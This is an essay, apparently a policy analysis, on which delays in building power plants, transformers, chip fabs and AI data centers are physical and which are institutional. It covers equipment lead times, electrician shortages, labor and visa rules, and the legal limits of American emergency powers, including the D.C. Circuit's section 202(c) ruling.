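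| Requirement in the 2023 edition | Physical or conventional? |
|---|---|
| Vent an explosion safely, or keep gas from building up | Physical; the design has to deal with the gas somehow |
| Indoors, keep groups of batteries to 50 kWh and 3 feet apart, unless a fire test supports another layout | A physical risk with conventional numbers |
| Outdoors, keep batteries 10 feet from buildings and property lines, with exceptions | A physical risk with a conventional distance |
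| Submit plans to local officials for approval | Institutional; the review may still catch a physical mistake |

The three-foot spacing is a cautious default for untested designs rather than a physical threshold, much as 40°C is a cautious default for lines that nobody monitors. The code lets officials approve tighter spacing when a large fire test shows that flames won't spread between groups of batteries. The test takes time because someone has to build the equipment, burn it and analyze the result. But a manufacturer can test a standard battery container once and sell thousands of them. If a city demands another test of the same container in the same arrangement, most of that wait is institutional.

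A waiver could safely remove the second test. If it also removed the first, the builder would have to guess how far apart to put the batteries, and a wrong guess could let a fire spread from one container to the next.

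## Which waits remain once every permit is granted?

If every permit, review and grid study were approved on the day a developer applied, a large gas plant would still take at least four years. It used to take about two. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) gives both estimates and attributes most of the difference to equipment. Its publisher, SemiAnalysis, is a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction. In PJM's territory, permitting caused 29% of the changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays caused 23%. Those percentages count changes rather than months, but they suggest that granting every permit would leave most causes of delay in place.

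### Turbines, transformers and breakers in late 2026

| Equipment | Reported | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines, typical lead time | June 2026 | 3–4 years, against about 18 months in the past |
| Gas turbines from GE Vernova, delivery dates on sale | December 2026 | 2030 to 2032 |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | June 2026 | 3–4 years, against about 18 months in the past |
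| Main transformers and high-voltage breakers for data centers | June 2026 | Some connections moved from 2027 to 2029 |

A new turbine customer can wait longer than the typical lead time. In July, GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The best evidence on waits for breakers is their effect on data centers. A utility may promise a developer 500 MW in 2027, then delay it to 2029 because it can't get the transformers and breakers sooner.

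GE Vernova (2026) reported that its gas turbine orders and reservations grew from 116 to 122 GW in the third quarter. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, which he said would effectively sell the company out through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. A simple formula gives the same answer:

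wait in line = capacity under contract / capacity the factory makes per year

GE Vernova plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030. At that rate, 150 GW of orders would take five years to fill. Doubling output would halve the wait. Waiving permits would not shorten it and could lengthen it by bringing in more orders.

The queue may be shorter than it looks, because up to 60 of the 150 GW would mainly be reservations for later delivery rather than firm orders. If customers gave up half of those reservations, the wait would fall by a year.

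### Inside a transformer's lead time

A large transformer goes through several stages between the order and the day it carries power.

| Stage | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | The buyer waits for a place on the production line | Factory capacity |
| Core and windings | Workers stack thin sheets of special steel and wind insulated copper coils | Steel supply, machines and skilled workers |
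| Drying | Heat and vacuum draw moisture out of the paper insulation | How fast water leaves the paper |
| Testing | Engineers apply voltages above the normal level to find hidden faults | The test procedure and space in the test bay |
| Transport and installation | Crews ship the transformer, often in parts, then reassemble it and fill it with oil | Weight, routes and special vehicles |

Drying and testing take days or weeks. A factory can't safely skip them, since damp insulation can fail once the transformer is in service.

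The old 18-month lead time covered all these stages, including any queue at the time, so the work itself took at most 18 months. Unless the work has become slower, between 18 and 30 months of today's lead time is extra waiting, which is at least half of the total. Some of the extra wait may come from suppliers of core steel or of bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current into the tank. GE Vernova agreed in October to buy Trench Group, which makes bushings, but the purchase doesn't by itself increase output.

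When a government waives permit rules, projects can end up waiting for equipment instead of approval. Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year, each takes 12 months to build and deliver, and 50 orders are already waiting (all invented figures). A new customer waits six months in line and gets the transformer after 18. If a government then approves 250 stalled projects at once, the last of them waits three years behind about 300 orders and gets its transformer after four. Many of those projects would finish little earlier than they would have without the waiver.

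### Why manufacturers expand cautiously

Strazik said that about 80% of the machinery for GE Vernova's planned expansion to 30 GW a year should be in place by the end of 2027, though new machines usually need another six to 12 months to reach their planned output. He saw no need for more capital to meet current demand, but he didn't treat 30 GW as a limit.

A manufacturer with a full order book can still lose money by building a factory. Suppose the factory costs $1 billion and earns $200 million a year when busy (these figures are also invented), so it needs five busy years to pay for itself. If orders cover only three years and demand then collapses, the owner loses $400 million. Buyers can take on some of that risk by paying early. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the value of a contract for nearly 8 GW of equipment at a SoftBank site in Ohio, although it doesn't expect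 shipments to increase much until 2028 and 2029.

Demand could fall. SemiAnalysis has warned that turbine orders might be at a temporary peak, and has reported a surge in turbines for resale. Strazik expects his contracts to keep growing, but cautioned that the industry had never experienced a market like this one. Manufacturers also benefit from scarcity. GE Vernova's new gas contracts are priced 10 to 20% higher, on a comparable basis, than at the end of last year.

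Past rules can also limit how much factories can produce today. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Many projects were never built. Since 2020, developers in PJM have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with fully signed connection agreements, largely because of permit denials, late equipment and failed financing. A transformer maker that had expanded to serve all those projects would have been left with unused capacity.

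Manufacturers have reason to plan only for the projects that get approved, so if permits were suddenly waived, factories would still be sized for the old pace. Part of today's supply delay probably comes from earlier institutional delay, but it is hard to say how much, because slow growth in electricity demand also held orders down. Anthropic argues that the American energy system went years without having to grow quickly. A permanent reform would give manufacturers more reason to expand than an emergency waiver, which might expire before the new machines were working at full speed.

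### Generating power on site

Developers can avoid some of these waits by choosing different equipment. Utilities mostly order large turbines, often for combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine with steam. These plants use gas most efficiently but can take four to six years from planning to operation. Data center developers increasingly buy smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells (which produce electricity from gas without burning it), which can start sooner. Trailer-mounted turbines, like those xAI brought to Memphis, can start sooner still.

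Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that getting around the shortage of large turbines "proved far easier than many had feared." Developers who generate on site typically ask for power in 2027 or 2028, while grid connection dates often slip toward 2030. Crusoe is expected to use 19 turbines of about 35 MW each at its Goodnight campus in Texas, or 665 MW in total.

When a data center runs on many small machines, one failure removes only about 5% of the supply. But the data center must still pay for its own spare machines, while a grid shares its spares among millions of customers. Data centers traditionally aimed to have power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of outage a year. Many of the AI data centers that Meta builds for itself aim for 99%, which allows about 88 hours, and have no backup generators. Leaving out the generators saves about $1 million per megawatt,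 or $1 billion at a 1 GW site. On-site power is therefore more practical for an AI company that can tolerate interruptions than for a hospital or a bank.

Solar panels and batteries need no turbines or gas pipeline, but supplying a constant load takes a lot of them. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a 1 GW data center needs at least 4 GW of panels. It also needs 14 GWh of storage to get through a 14-hour night, before any allowance for losses or cloudy days. A developer who adds gas generators for bad weather has to order those too.

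Solar contributes less to the grid's reliability as more of it is built, because the panels all produce power at about the same hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect solar and batteries each to add more than 20 GW a year to the American grid. But they estimate that the capacity planners can count on will grow by barely 15 GW a year from all sources, while data centers will add 21 GW of demand in 2026.

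SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 40 GW of on-site power at American data centers by 2028. Tim Hade, an executive at Voltus, which helps electricity customers sell their flexibility, considers that timeline a fantasy. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* reports that he expects batteries and flexible demand to matter more over the next three to five years. Both sides have a commercial interest, but the forecast warrants caution because developers have started building only a small part of the on-site gas generation that Texas has permitted. Even the companies pushing hardest for off-grid projects now say they want a grid connection eventually.

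### Is power a bottleneck for American AI?

The research organization Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Its collection *AI energy use* includes a December 2025 essay by Anson Ho and three colleagues that makes the case under the title *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*

The economics of AI make that view plausible. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe power as a mostly insignificant part of a data center's total cost, and they infer from Anthropic's margins that a gigawatt of computing can bring in tens of billions of dollars a year. If the figure is $20 billion, a company that gets a gigawatt of power a year late forgoes that much revenue. Much of the money would have gone to other costs, but the company could still afford to pay several billion dollars extra for generators that arrive on time, which a homebuilder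 or a steel mill couldn't.

This reasoning depends on AI revenue staying high and on extra money producing more equipment rather than just raising its price. Power is also more likely to be a minor constraint if something else is scarcer. SemiAnalysis' *To Boldly Go* describes a future in which heavy investment overcomes the turbine shortage and chip capacity remains harder to add than data center capacity. Power would then have slack in the project schedule, so a late transformer would not add to the delay if the chips arrived even later.

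Whether a transformer ordered now would arrive in time depends on when AI companies need the power. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that American AI's power demand would grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Huq (2025). Anthropic expected the sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. With a lead time of three to four years, the transformer would arrive between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030. It could help meet the 2030 demand but would be too late for 2028.

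The shortage will be hardest to get around for the largest projects. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the biggest single training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. That equals six to 24 plants the size of Crusoe's at Goodnight. The upper end is more than half of GE Vernova's planned annual output.

Estimates of how much spare power the grid has also conflict. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the spare power to run out by 2027, while Norris and colleagues at Duke found ample room for customers that cut their use when demand is highest. The SemiAnalysis estimate mostly assumes that new customers won't make these cuts.

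### Delayed and canceled data centers in 2026

The case against Epoch AI's view drew wide attention in the spring. In February, the data firm Sightline Climate reported that up to half of the data center projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) noted that up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) says that by April Bloomberg was reporting that up to half of the data centers planned in the United States for 2026 might be delayed or canceled.

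Sightline's own numbers were less alarming than the headlines. The firm had found only nine cancellations, and the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025 was a record. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, objected that most of the "delayed" projects were early announcements that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Their own forecast for the data centers that the biggest technology companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1% over six months. They were defending a dataset that SemiAnalysis sells, but the objection is sound, because a project that never ordered a transformer can't be evidence of a transformer shortage.

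Satellite images are better evidence, and they show delays. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the analytics company SynMax found about 40% of AI data center sites might miss their dates by more than three months. The companies denied it. SynMax's *Datacenter delays are a $3 billion earnings problem* added that several projects were ahead of public expectations, while about 4.5 GW had slipped to late 2027.

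Delays of this length slow AI's growth without stopping it. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, a three-month delay to every project would leave it about 19% lower on any given date than it would have been without the delay. A two-year delay, like the slips from 2027 to 2029, would leave it about 81% lower.

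Most of the expected delay at Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle, is institutional, so it is weak evidence that equipment would hold AI back if permits were automatic. The campus was supposed to start operating in 2026. Its developer planned two gas plants, each just under the pollution threshold for a stricter permit, and the state doubted that they would stay below it. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, but those need gas too. A state agency had already refused the gas pipeline a route across public land in March, and federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline in May. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, although Oracle was still telling investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Turbine supply may also have been a constraint, since one of the plants had no firm turbine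 order and, according to its application, the choice of models depended on what was available to buy.

A data center in New Jersey, built for the cloud company Nebius, is a better guide to what happens after approval. The developer planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months by using prefabricated parts, but late deliveries added two months. The building went up quickly, but installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the whole phase took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

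### What money, factories and technology could shorten

From the easiest to the hardest to shorten, the waits that remain after approval are:

1. **A buyer's place in line.** Money can shorten this at once, as when Anthropic took over another company's generator orders, but some other buyer then waits longer.
2. **Engines, fuel cells and batteries.** More factories would shorten the wait, and developers have already found new suppliers faster than many expected.
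3. **Large turbines and transformers.** These also need more factories, but the factories take years to build and equip, and their owners need to believe that demand will last. Robots that could build factories would help here.
4. **Assembly on site.** More prefabrication and better machines could shorten it. Extra money helps less where there aren't enough trained electricians.
5. **Drying, curing, transport, testing and start-up.** Better technology may shorten some of these steps, but some time will remain after all three remedies. The old two-year schedule for a gas plant is a rough upper limit on how long the physical work takes with present methods, because it included some waiting for equipment.

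## How much do labor rules slow construction?

American contractors blame delays on a lack of workers more often than on anything else, but repealing every labor rule would leave most of that shortage in place. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 42% of construction firms reported that shortages of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects. Late or scarce electrical equipment had delayed projects at 29% of firms, and government delays, such as a lack of approvals or inspectors, at 26%. These percentages show how many firms had delays, not how long the delays lasted. The association also lobbies for contractors, who would gain from more public spending on training.

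A shortage of trained workers is a supply delay, and rules that limit who may do the work can make it worse. Other rules govern pay and safety. Governments can relax all of these rules, but few such changes would add trained workers such as electricians.

| Rule | Who can relax it | Effect on the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician's license | State legislatures and licensing boards | Admits people with less training or from other states |
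| Limit on apprentices per licensed electrician | Usually the state | Allows bigger crews, with less supervision |
| Work visas | The federal government | Brings in people trained abroad |
| Minimum pay on federal projects | The president, in a national emergency | None, or worse if lower pay puts workers off |
| Agreement with unions covering a whole project | The public agency or owner that asked for it | None, though it can change who gets hired |
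| Safety rules | Federal and state safety regulators | Crews may work faster, at greater risk |

### How short of electricians is the United States?

Electricians are the hardest trade to hire. Of the firms with openings for them, 81% told the Associated General Contractors of America that they had trouble filling the jobs, but nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many more electricians are needed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* puts the workforce at 821,000 in 2025 and projects about 72,700 openings a year until 2035. Those openings don't measure the shortage, although they are often cited as evidence of one. The bureau expects the workforce to grow by only 75,900 over the decade, so roughly 90% of the openings will replace people who retire or change occupation. In testimony to Congress for electrical contractors, Sherwood cited an industry estimate that construction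 needed to attract 349,000 workers in 2026, but that figure covers every trade.

Among firms that reported on the effects of data center projects, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers and 49% said they had pushed up wages. Yet 37% of all firms had cut headcount by at least 5% over the year, slightly more than had expanded by that much. The shortage is therefore partly a mismatch of skills and locations, and data center builders can fill their own jobs by offering higher pay to electricians working on hospitals or housing.

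Training more electricians is slow because an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work each year. *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026) reported a surge in applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships, but Quartz calculates that people who started in 2024 or 2025 will qualify between 2028 and 2030 at the earliest. Some will qualify after the building boom that attracted them has ended.

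Part of this wait is institutional, because the required number of hours is a policy choice. At 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, 8,000 hours take four years. A state that accepted 6,000 would get its electricians a year sooner, but with a quarter less practice. Apprentices who worked 60 hours a week would reach 8,000 in about two years and eight months, though tired beginners may learn less and make more mistakes.

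Relaxing the limit on apprentices could help sooner. Suppose a firm has 100 licensed electricians and its state allows one apprentice for each, so it can send out 200 people. If the state allowed two, the firm could send out 300. Output would rise by less than half, since apprentices work more slowly and each electrician would spend more time checking them. But the firm would be training twice as many people, so this waiver, unlike most, would eventually reduce the shortage of electricians.

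Licensing rules can also keep trained people out of places that need them. Half of the firms in the contractors' survey said that available candidates were unqualified, but the question combined missing skills with missing certificates and licenses. A state can quickly solve a licensing problem by recognizing another state's license, but training someone to wire a switchboard takes years.

### Do wage rules and union agreements cause delay?

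A prevailing-wage rule sets minimum pay on public construction, usually at what local workers in the same trade earn. The main federal rule is the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931. A project labor agreement is a contract with unions that sets pay, hours and hiring terms for a whole project before work begins, usually in return for a promise not to strike.

Research on prevailing-wage rules and union agreements has mostly measured costs or bids, and seldom finish dates. In 2005 Sarah Dunn, John Quigley and Larry Rosenthal estimated that prevailing-wage rules raised the cost of subsidized housing in California by 9 to 37%, depending on the method. Studies of school construction, by Hamid Azari-Rad, Peter Philips and Mark Prus among others, found no clear effect. Findings on union agreements are also mixed. Jason Ward of RAND estimated in 2021 that an agreement covering larger subsidized housing projects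 in Los Angeles raised their construction costs by about 15%. Dale Belman and colleagues (2010) found that Massachusetts schools built under such agreements cost more, but could not attribute the difference to the agreements after accounting for other features of the schools.

The effect of these rules is hard to measure, mainly because they apply more often to large, complicated projects in cities with strong unions, and those projects would be expensive anyway. Supporters also argue that higher pay attracts more productive workers, who need fewer hours to do the same job.

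As with nuclear plants, we couldn't infer the effect on construction time from the cost figure, even if that figure were undisputed. An agreement could slow a project by discouraging bidders, or speed it up by preventing a strike and giving the contractor access to a union's list of available electricians.

Waiving federal wage rules would probably have little effect on AI data center construction, because Davis-Bacon generally covers public construction and most data centers are private. A minimum wage also has no effect where contractors already pay more to keep their workers, and 55% of firms had raised hourly workers' base pay by more than they had the year before. George W. Bush suspended Davis-Bacon for two months in 2005 in areas hit by Hurricane Katrina, which lowered the legal minimum there but couldn't increase the number of trained workers.

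### Why did TSMC's Arizona plant take longer than its plant in Japan?

People often illustrate how slowly Americans build by comparing two chip factories, or fabs, built by the Taiwanese company TSMC, one in Arizona and the other in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. Retellings often exaggerate the gap by measuring to different end points. Interconnected, a technology blog, credits Japanese workers with building Kumamoto in 20 months, but that covers only the building, and the factory took about another year to produce chips in volume. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* gives nearly five years from groundbreaking to production in Arizona, a figure that TSMC's own dates contradict.

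| | Arizona, first plant | Kumamoto, first plant |
|---|---|---|
| Construction began | April 2021 | April 2022 |
| Volume production began | Last quarter of 2024 | End of 2024 |
| Time between | 42–44 months | About 32 months |
| Chips | 4-nanometer, among the most advanced | Older types, 12 to 28 nanometers |

The real gap is 10 to 12 months, and there are several explanations for it.

**Skills.** In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said Arizona had too few people who could install equipment in a chip factory. The company postponed the planned start of production to 2025 and brought in technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. Production eventually started before 2025. Fortune (2023) reported that 12,000 people were on the site every day, so the shortage was of a narrow specialty. Business Reporter said TSMC also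 brought half of its construction workers from Texas.

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the Arizona plant had taken at least twice as long as one in Taiwan and partly blamed local building rules and permits, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*. But part of his complaint was that Arizona had too few rules for building chip factories. TSMC paid experts to work with the local government, and they wrote 18,000 rules at a cost of $35 million. A waiver couldn't have helped, because TSMC was waiting for someone to decide what would be acceptable.

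Herbert Blaschitz is an executive at Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 fabs. He told Semiconductor Digest that an American fab takes 38 months from permits and design to first production, compared with about 20 months for a very large one in Taiwan. He attributed Taiwan's speed to its suppliers and its experienced crews, who can work from drawings with half the usual detail.

**Working hours.** Kumamoto's builders worked seven days a week and finished the building in 20 months. At the same daily rate, a five-day week would have stretched that to 28 months, which would account for most of the gap with Arizona. This overstates the effect, because some processes, such as concrete curing, continue on days off. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* likewise says that construction in Taiwan runs around the clock, while American builders don't work that way.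 Federal law generally requires overtime pay after 40 hours a week but doesn't cap an adult's hours, so the obstacles to longer schedules are mainly money, custom and finding a second crew. A shortage of installers makes a night shift harder to staff.

Permits probably don't explain most of the difference between the United States and Taiwan. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 finding by White House science advisers that permits for larger American fabs can take 12 to 18 months. Subtracting all of that from Exyte's 38 months still leaves 20 to 26 months, while construction alone takes about 13 months in Taiwan. This subtraction combines figures from two sources and ignores any overlap between permitting and design.

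A larger sample suggests the same. VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) used industry data on 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020. From the start of construction to production, they took an average of 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. VerWey attributes part of the slowdown to permits, but his figures exclude permitting before construction. Permits needed after construction began could still have contributed, and so could a loss of experience, since the number of new American fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s.

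Kumamoto wasn't fast by this measure either. It took 32 months, or about 975 days, well above the Japanese average, though modern fabs are bigger and the industry data may count an earlier stage of production. The plant had unusual political support. Japan's economy minister inspected the site, and officials often checked on progress, according to Asia Business Daily's *How TSMC's Japan Factory Completed in 2 Years*.

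Like Vogtle and the South Korean reactors, the two plants differ in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed. Comparing later plants in the same place is more useful. In Japan, construction of TSMC's second Kumamoto plant was late partly because workers traveling to the first had clogged local roads (Fortune, 2025). In Arizona, TSMC now plans to build fabs in about two years each because it has found reliable contractors and learned where the bottlenecks are. It has moved the start of production at its second plant there from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). If it meets these dates under much the same labor rules, inexperience probably caused much of the first plant's delay.

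### When immigration enforcement stops the work

Easing visa rules can relieve a labor shortage faster than changing other labor rules, because the workers admitted are already trained. In 2023 TSMC was negotiating faster visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC allocates $20 billion to Arizona expansion* reports that visa rules are still complicating the company's labor shortage in Arizona.

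Enforcing the same rules can stop a project that already has its workers. On September 4, 2025, immigration agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. They detained about 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, many of whom had come to install equipment. Construction stopped, and most of the Koreans flew home about a week later. Within days of the raid, Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, forecast that it would delay the plant by at least two to three months.

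The American and South Korean governments then set up talks on visas, and the United States confirmed that Koreans could use short-term business visas to install and repair equipment. This counts as an institutional delay because an official's decision could have prevented it. The engineers were already trained, and officials only had to settle in advance which visa they should carry. But the raid also made it a supply delay, since specialists who have been detained may not want to come back.

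Immigration enforcement can also reduce the workforce at sites that agents never visit. Fortune (2026) describes a contractor who lost half his workers after a raid on another site nearly 230 miles away. In the 2026 contractors' survey, 6% of firms reported a visit by immigration agents within six months, but 12% had workers leave or stay away because of actual or rumored enforcement, and 16% had subcontractors who lost workers. The other 71% reported no effect.

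### What would change if robots did the work?

Robots that could wire a building would ease the shortage without the wait for apprentices to qualify. Contractors don't seem to expect such robots soon. About half think AI and robotics will help construction over the next five years, but they expect AI to affect their own firms most in office work such as estimating, reviewing contracts and scheduling.

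Most states require electricians to pass a test and hold a license, and it is unclear whose license would cover a robot's work. One electrician might direct ten robots if the state treated them as tools, but ten robots working at human speed would need ten licensed electricians if the state treated them as unlicensed workers and allowed only one per electrician. Under the second rule, the shortage of electricians would continue even if capable robots were plentiful, though the state could change the rule without waiting for better robots.

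Inspections would also take up more of the schedule. Suppose a crew does ten days of wiring and then waits two days for an inspector. Robots that worked ten times faster would finish the wiring in one day, but the whole stage would go from 12 days to three, which is only four times faster. The wait would take up two thirds of that time instead of one sixth. More inspectors or automatic testing could shorten it, but someone with legal authority would still have to accept the result.

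Liability might slow the adoption of robots even where the law allows them. If a robot's wiring starts a fire, the owner, the contractor, the manufacturer and the electrician who approved it could all argue over who pays. Until courts or legislatures settle this, insurers may insist that a person check each connection, which would cancel much of the labor savings.

Regulators would need to sort safety rules by whom they protect. Heat-exposure limits and fall-protection requirements serve no purpose on a site without people, so regulators could drop them there without the worker deaths that can follow when human crews rush. Where people and heavy robots work together, builders might need to separate them more than they do now. The electrical code would matter as much as before, because it also protects the people who later use the building. Prevailing-wage laws would apply only to human workers,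 but by making their labor more expensive, they could encourage contractors to buy robots sooner.

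## What legal powers allow governments to suspend review?

Declaring an emergency lets American officials use specific powers that Congress wrote into other laws, each with its own conditions. It does not let them suspend environmental law in general, and state permits, local zoning, property rights and private contracts mostly stay in force. The weakest of the powers Congress has granted only shorten a review. The strongest, which covers barriers on the border with Mexico, lets one official waive every legal requirement except those in the Constitution. No official has comparable authority over power plants or data centers.

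### What an emergency declaration does

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency, publishes the declaration and names the legal provisions he intends to use. Kranz (2026) notes in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* that the act neither defines an emergency nor grants any emergency powers. Those powers come from other laws, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counts about 150 provisions that grant them. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end one sooner, but the president can veto that decision, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

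President Trump declared an energy emergency on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025) directed agencies to use any "lawful emergency authorities" to speed up energy projects. It defines energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and geothermal heat, but not wind or solar power. A gas plant could therefore qualify, but apparently not the data center it supplies. According to the Federal Register (2026), Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026, so it will lapse in January 2027 unless he renews it again.

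The word "lawful" limits the order considerably. For example, the order directs agencies to the Army Corps of Engineers' emergency procedure for permits to fill wetlands. The Corps can use that procedure only if it finds that ordinary processing would risk an unacceptable hazard to life, a significant loss of property, or immediate and unforeseen economic hardship. A forecast that electricity will be scarce in five years doesn't obviously meet that test.

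Courts have been reluctant to decide whether an emergency exists. In 2020 a federal court declined to rule on President Trump's first emergency declaration about the southern border, because Congress had given judges no standard to apply. But courts check whether an agency has met the conditions of the specific power it used. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down President Biden's cancellation of student debt without questioning the COVID-19 emergency behind it. Congress had let the government "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency, and the Court held that this did not include rewriting them completely.

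The main lawsuit over the energy emergency follows that approach. The states argue that agencies have used emergency powers whose own conditions are not met, but they don't ask the court to strike down the declaration itself. Fifteen states brought the case in May 2025 (Shuchart, Petrillo and Opheim, 2025, *State of Washington v. Trump*). Colorado and New Mexico joined in January 2026, when the states also added the Interior Department as a defendant. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the states' claims of harm "speculative" (Farah, 2026, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). The Climate Litigation Database still listed no ruling on August 21, 2026, when agencies had been using the emergency procedures for well over a year.

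### Environmental reviews in 14 or 28 days

Emergency procedures under NEPA let an agency act before it finishes a review, or replace the usual review with a shorter one. CEQ's government-wide rule is gone, so each agency relies on its own. The Interior Department's rule applies only if the responsible official finds that an emergency exists, and only to actions needed to control the emergency's immediate effects.

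In April 2025 the department extended this rule to the energy projects covered by Trump's order. A developer can opt for an environmental assessment in about 14 days instead of the year the law otherwise allows, or an environmental impact statement in about 28 days instead of two years. The department also shortened its consultations on endangered species and historic places. It still has to write the assessment or statement, and the project still needs any permits that other agencies and the state require.

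The department saves much of the time by giving outsiders less chance to respond. When it reviewed the reopening of the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah, it sought no public comments and gave tribes one week to raise concerns. It completed the environmental impact statement for an expansion of Wyoming's Black Butte coal mine in 28 days, although the mine is expected to produce coal until 2039. Kranz doubts that such projects fit a rule meant for emergencies. The objection seems strong, because coal that will take months or years to reach a power plant can't control the immediate effects of an emergency.

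Emergency reviews face the same court challenges as ordinary ones. But under the permitting law of December 2026, a project's approval generally stays in force while the agency corrects a faulty review. If courts apply that rule to them, a developer would risk less by choosing a 14-day study than it would have a year earlier.

### Emergency orders to power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act can override environmental limits directly. It lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to run or require a temporary connection between facilities, without notice or a hearing. The power applies in wartime and in emergencies caused by a jump in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants or fuel, or "other causes." If obeying the order means breaking an environmental law, the owner is not liable, even if a court later cancels the order. An order that conflicts with environmental law can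 last only 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it without limit.

National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 such emergency orders between 1977 and 2024, and 61 in the last two years. The older ones were mostly brief responses to storms, heat or cold. Some lasted longer because they covered the time needed to build a permanent solution. In 2005, for instance, the department ordered a coal plant near Washington, D.C., to run at higher levels whenever one of two transmission lines was out of service. The last order in that case was due to end just after two new lines were scheduled to be finished.

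The recent orders have mostly kept old plants from closing. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, had planned for years to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant at the end of May 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan, finding that other sources would more than replace the plant's output. Eight days before the closing date, the department ordered the utility to keep the plant available, and it later renewed the order four times. In the first renewal, the department cited forecast growth in AI data centers as part of the continuing emergency.

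Michigan and other challengers took the first order to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. At the May 2026 hearing, Huq reported, a Justice Department lawyer argued that it was up to the Energy Secretary to decide whether an emergency existed. The court rejected that view on September 11 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). It held that section 202(c) covers only grid risks that need an immediate response from the Energy Department in particular. The department must find that the responsible state has not acted, and will not act, in time.

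An emergency can still concern a future event. The court gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that could cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acts now. But the department's claim that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years did not qualify, because states and grid operators deal with such risks through ordinary planning. The ruling protects a division of authority in which states decide what kinds of power plants to have and where to put them. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), whose authors had filed a brief in the case, had defended that division.

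The court canceled the first Campbell order almost 16 months after the department issued it, and more than a year after it expired. A government that issues a series of 90-day orders can therefore do most of what it wants before a court decides whether any of them was legal.

On December 4 the D.C. Circuit refused to reconsider its decision (Goldberg, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*, 2026). The Energy Department can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case, normally within 90 days of that refusal, or by early March 2027. Challenges to the four renewals were still pending when the court ruled in September (law firm Benesch, *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority*, 2026). Several lawsuits over other plants had been on hold until the ruling (Grist, *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*).

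The ruling does not end the energy emergency. Ted Kelly, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, which was one of the challengers, told Grist that presidents can declare emergencies "as much as you want," but that what they can then do depends on the facts and the law.

Even a valid order under section 202(c) can use only plants and wires that exist or can be connected quickly. In principle, it might let a company run a finished gas plant before its air permit arrived, because the protection from liability covers environmental law generally. But the department would have to show a danger to the grid that the state could not handle, and a data center owner's wish to start earlier would almost certainly not be enough.

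### Priority orders for turbines and transformers

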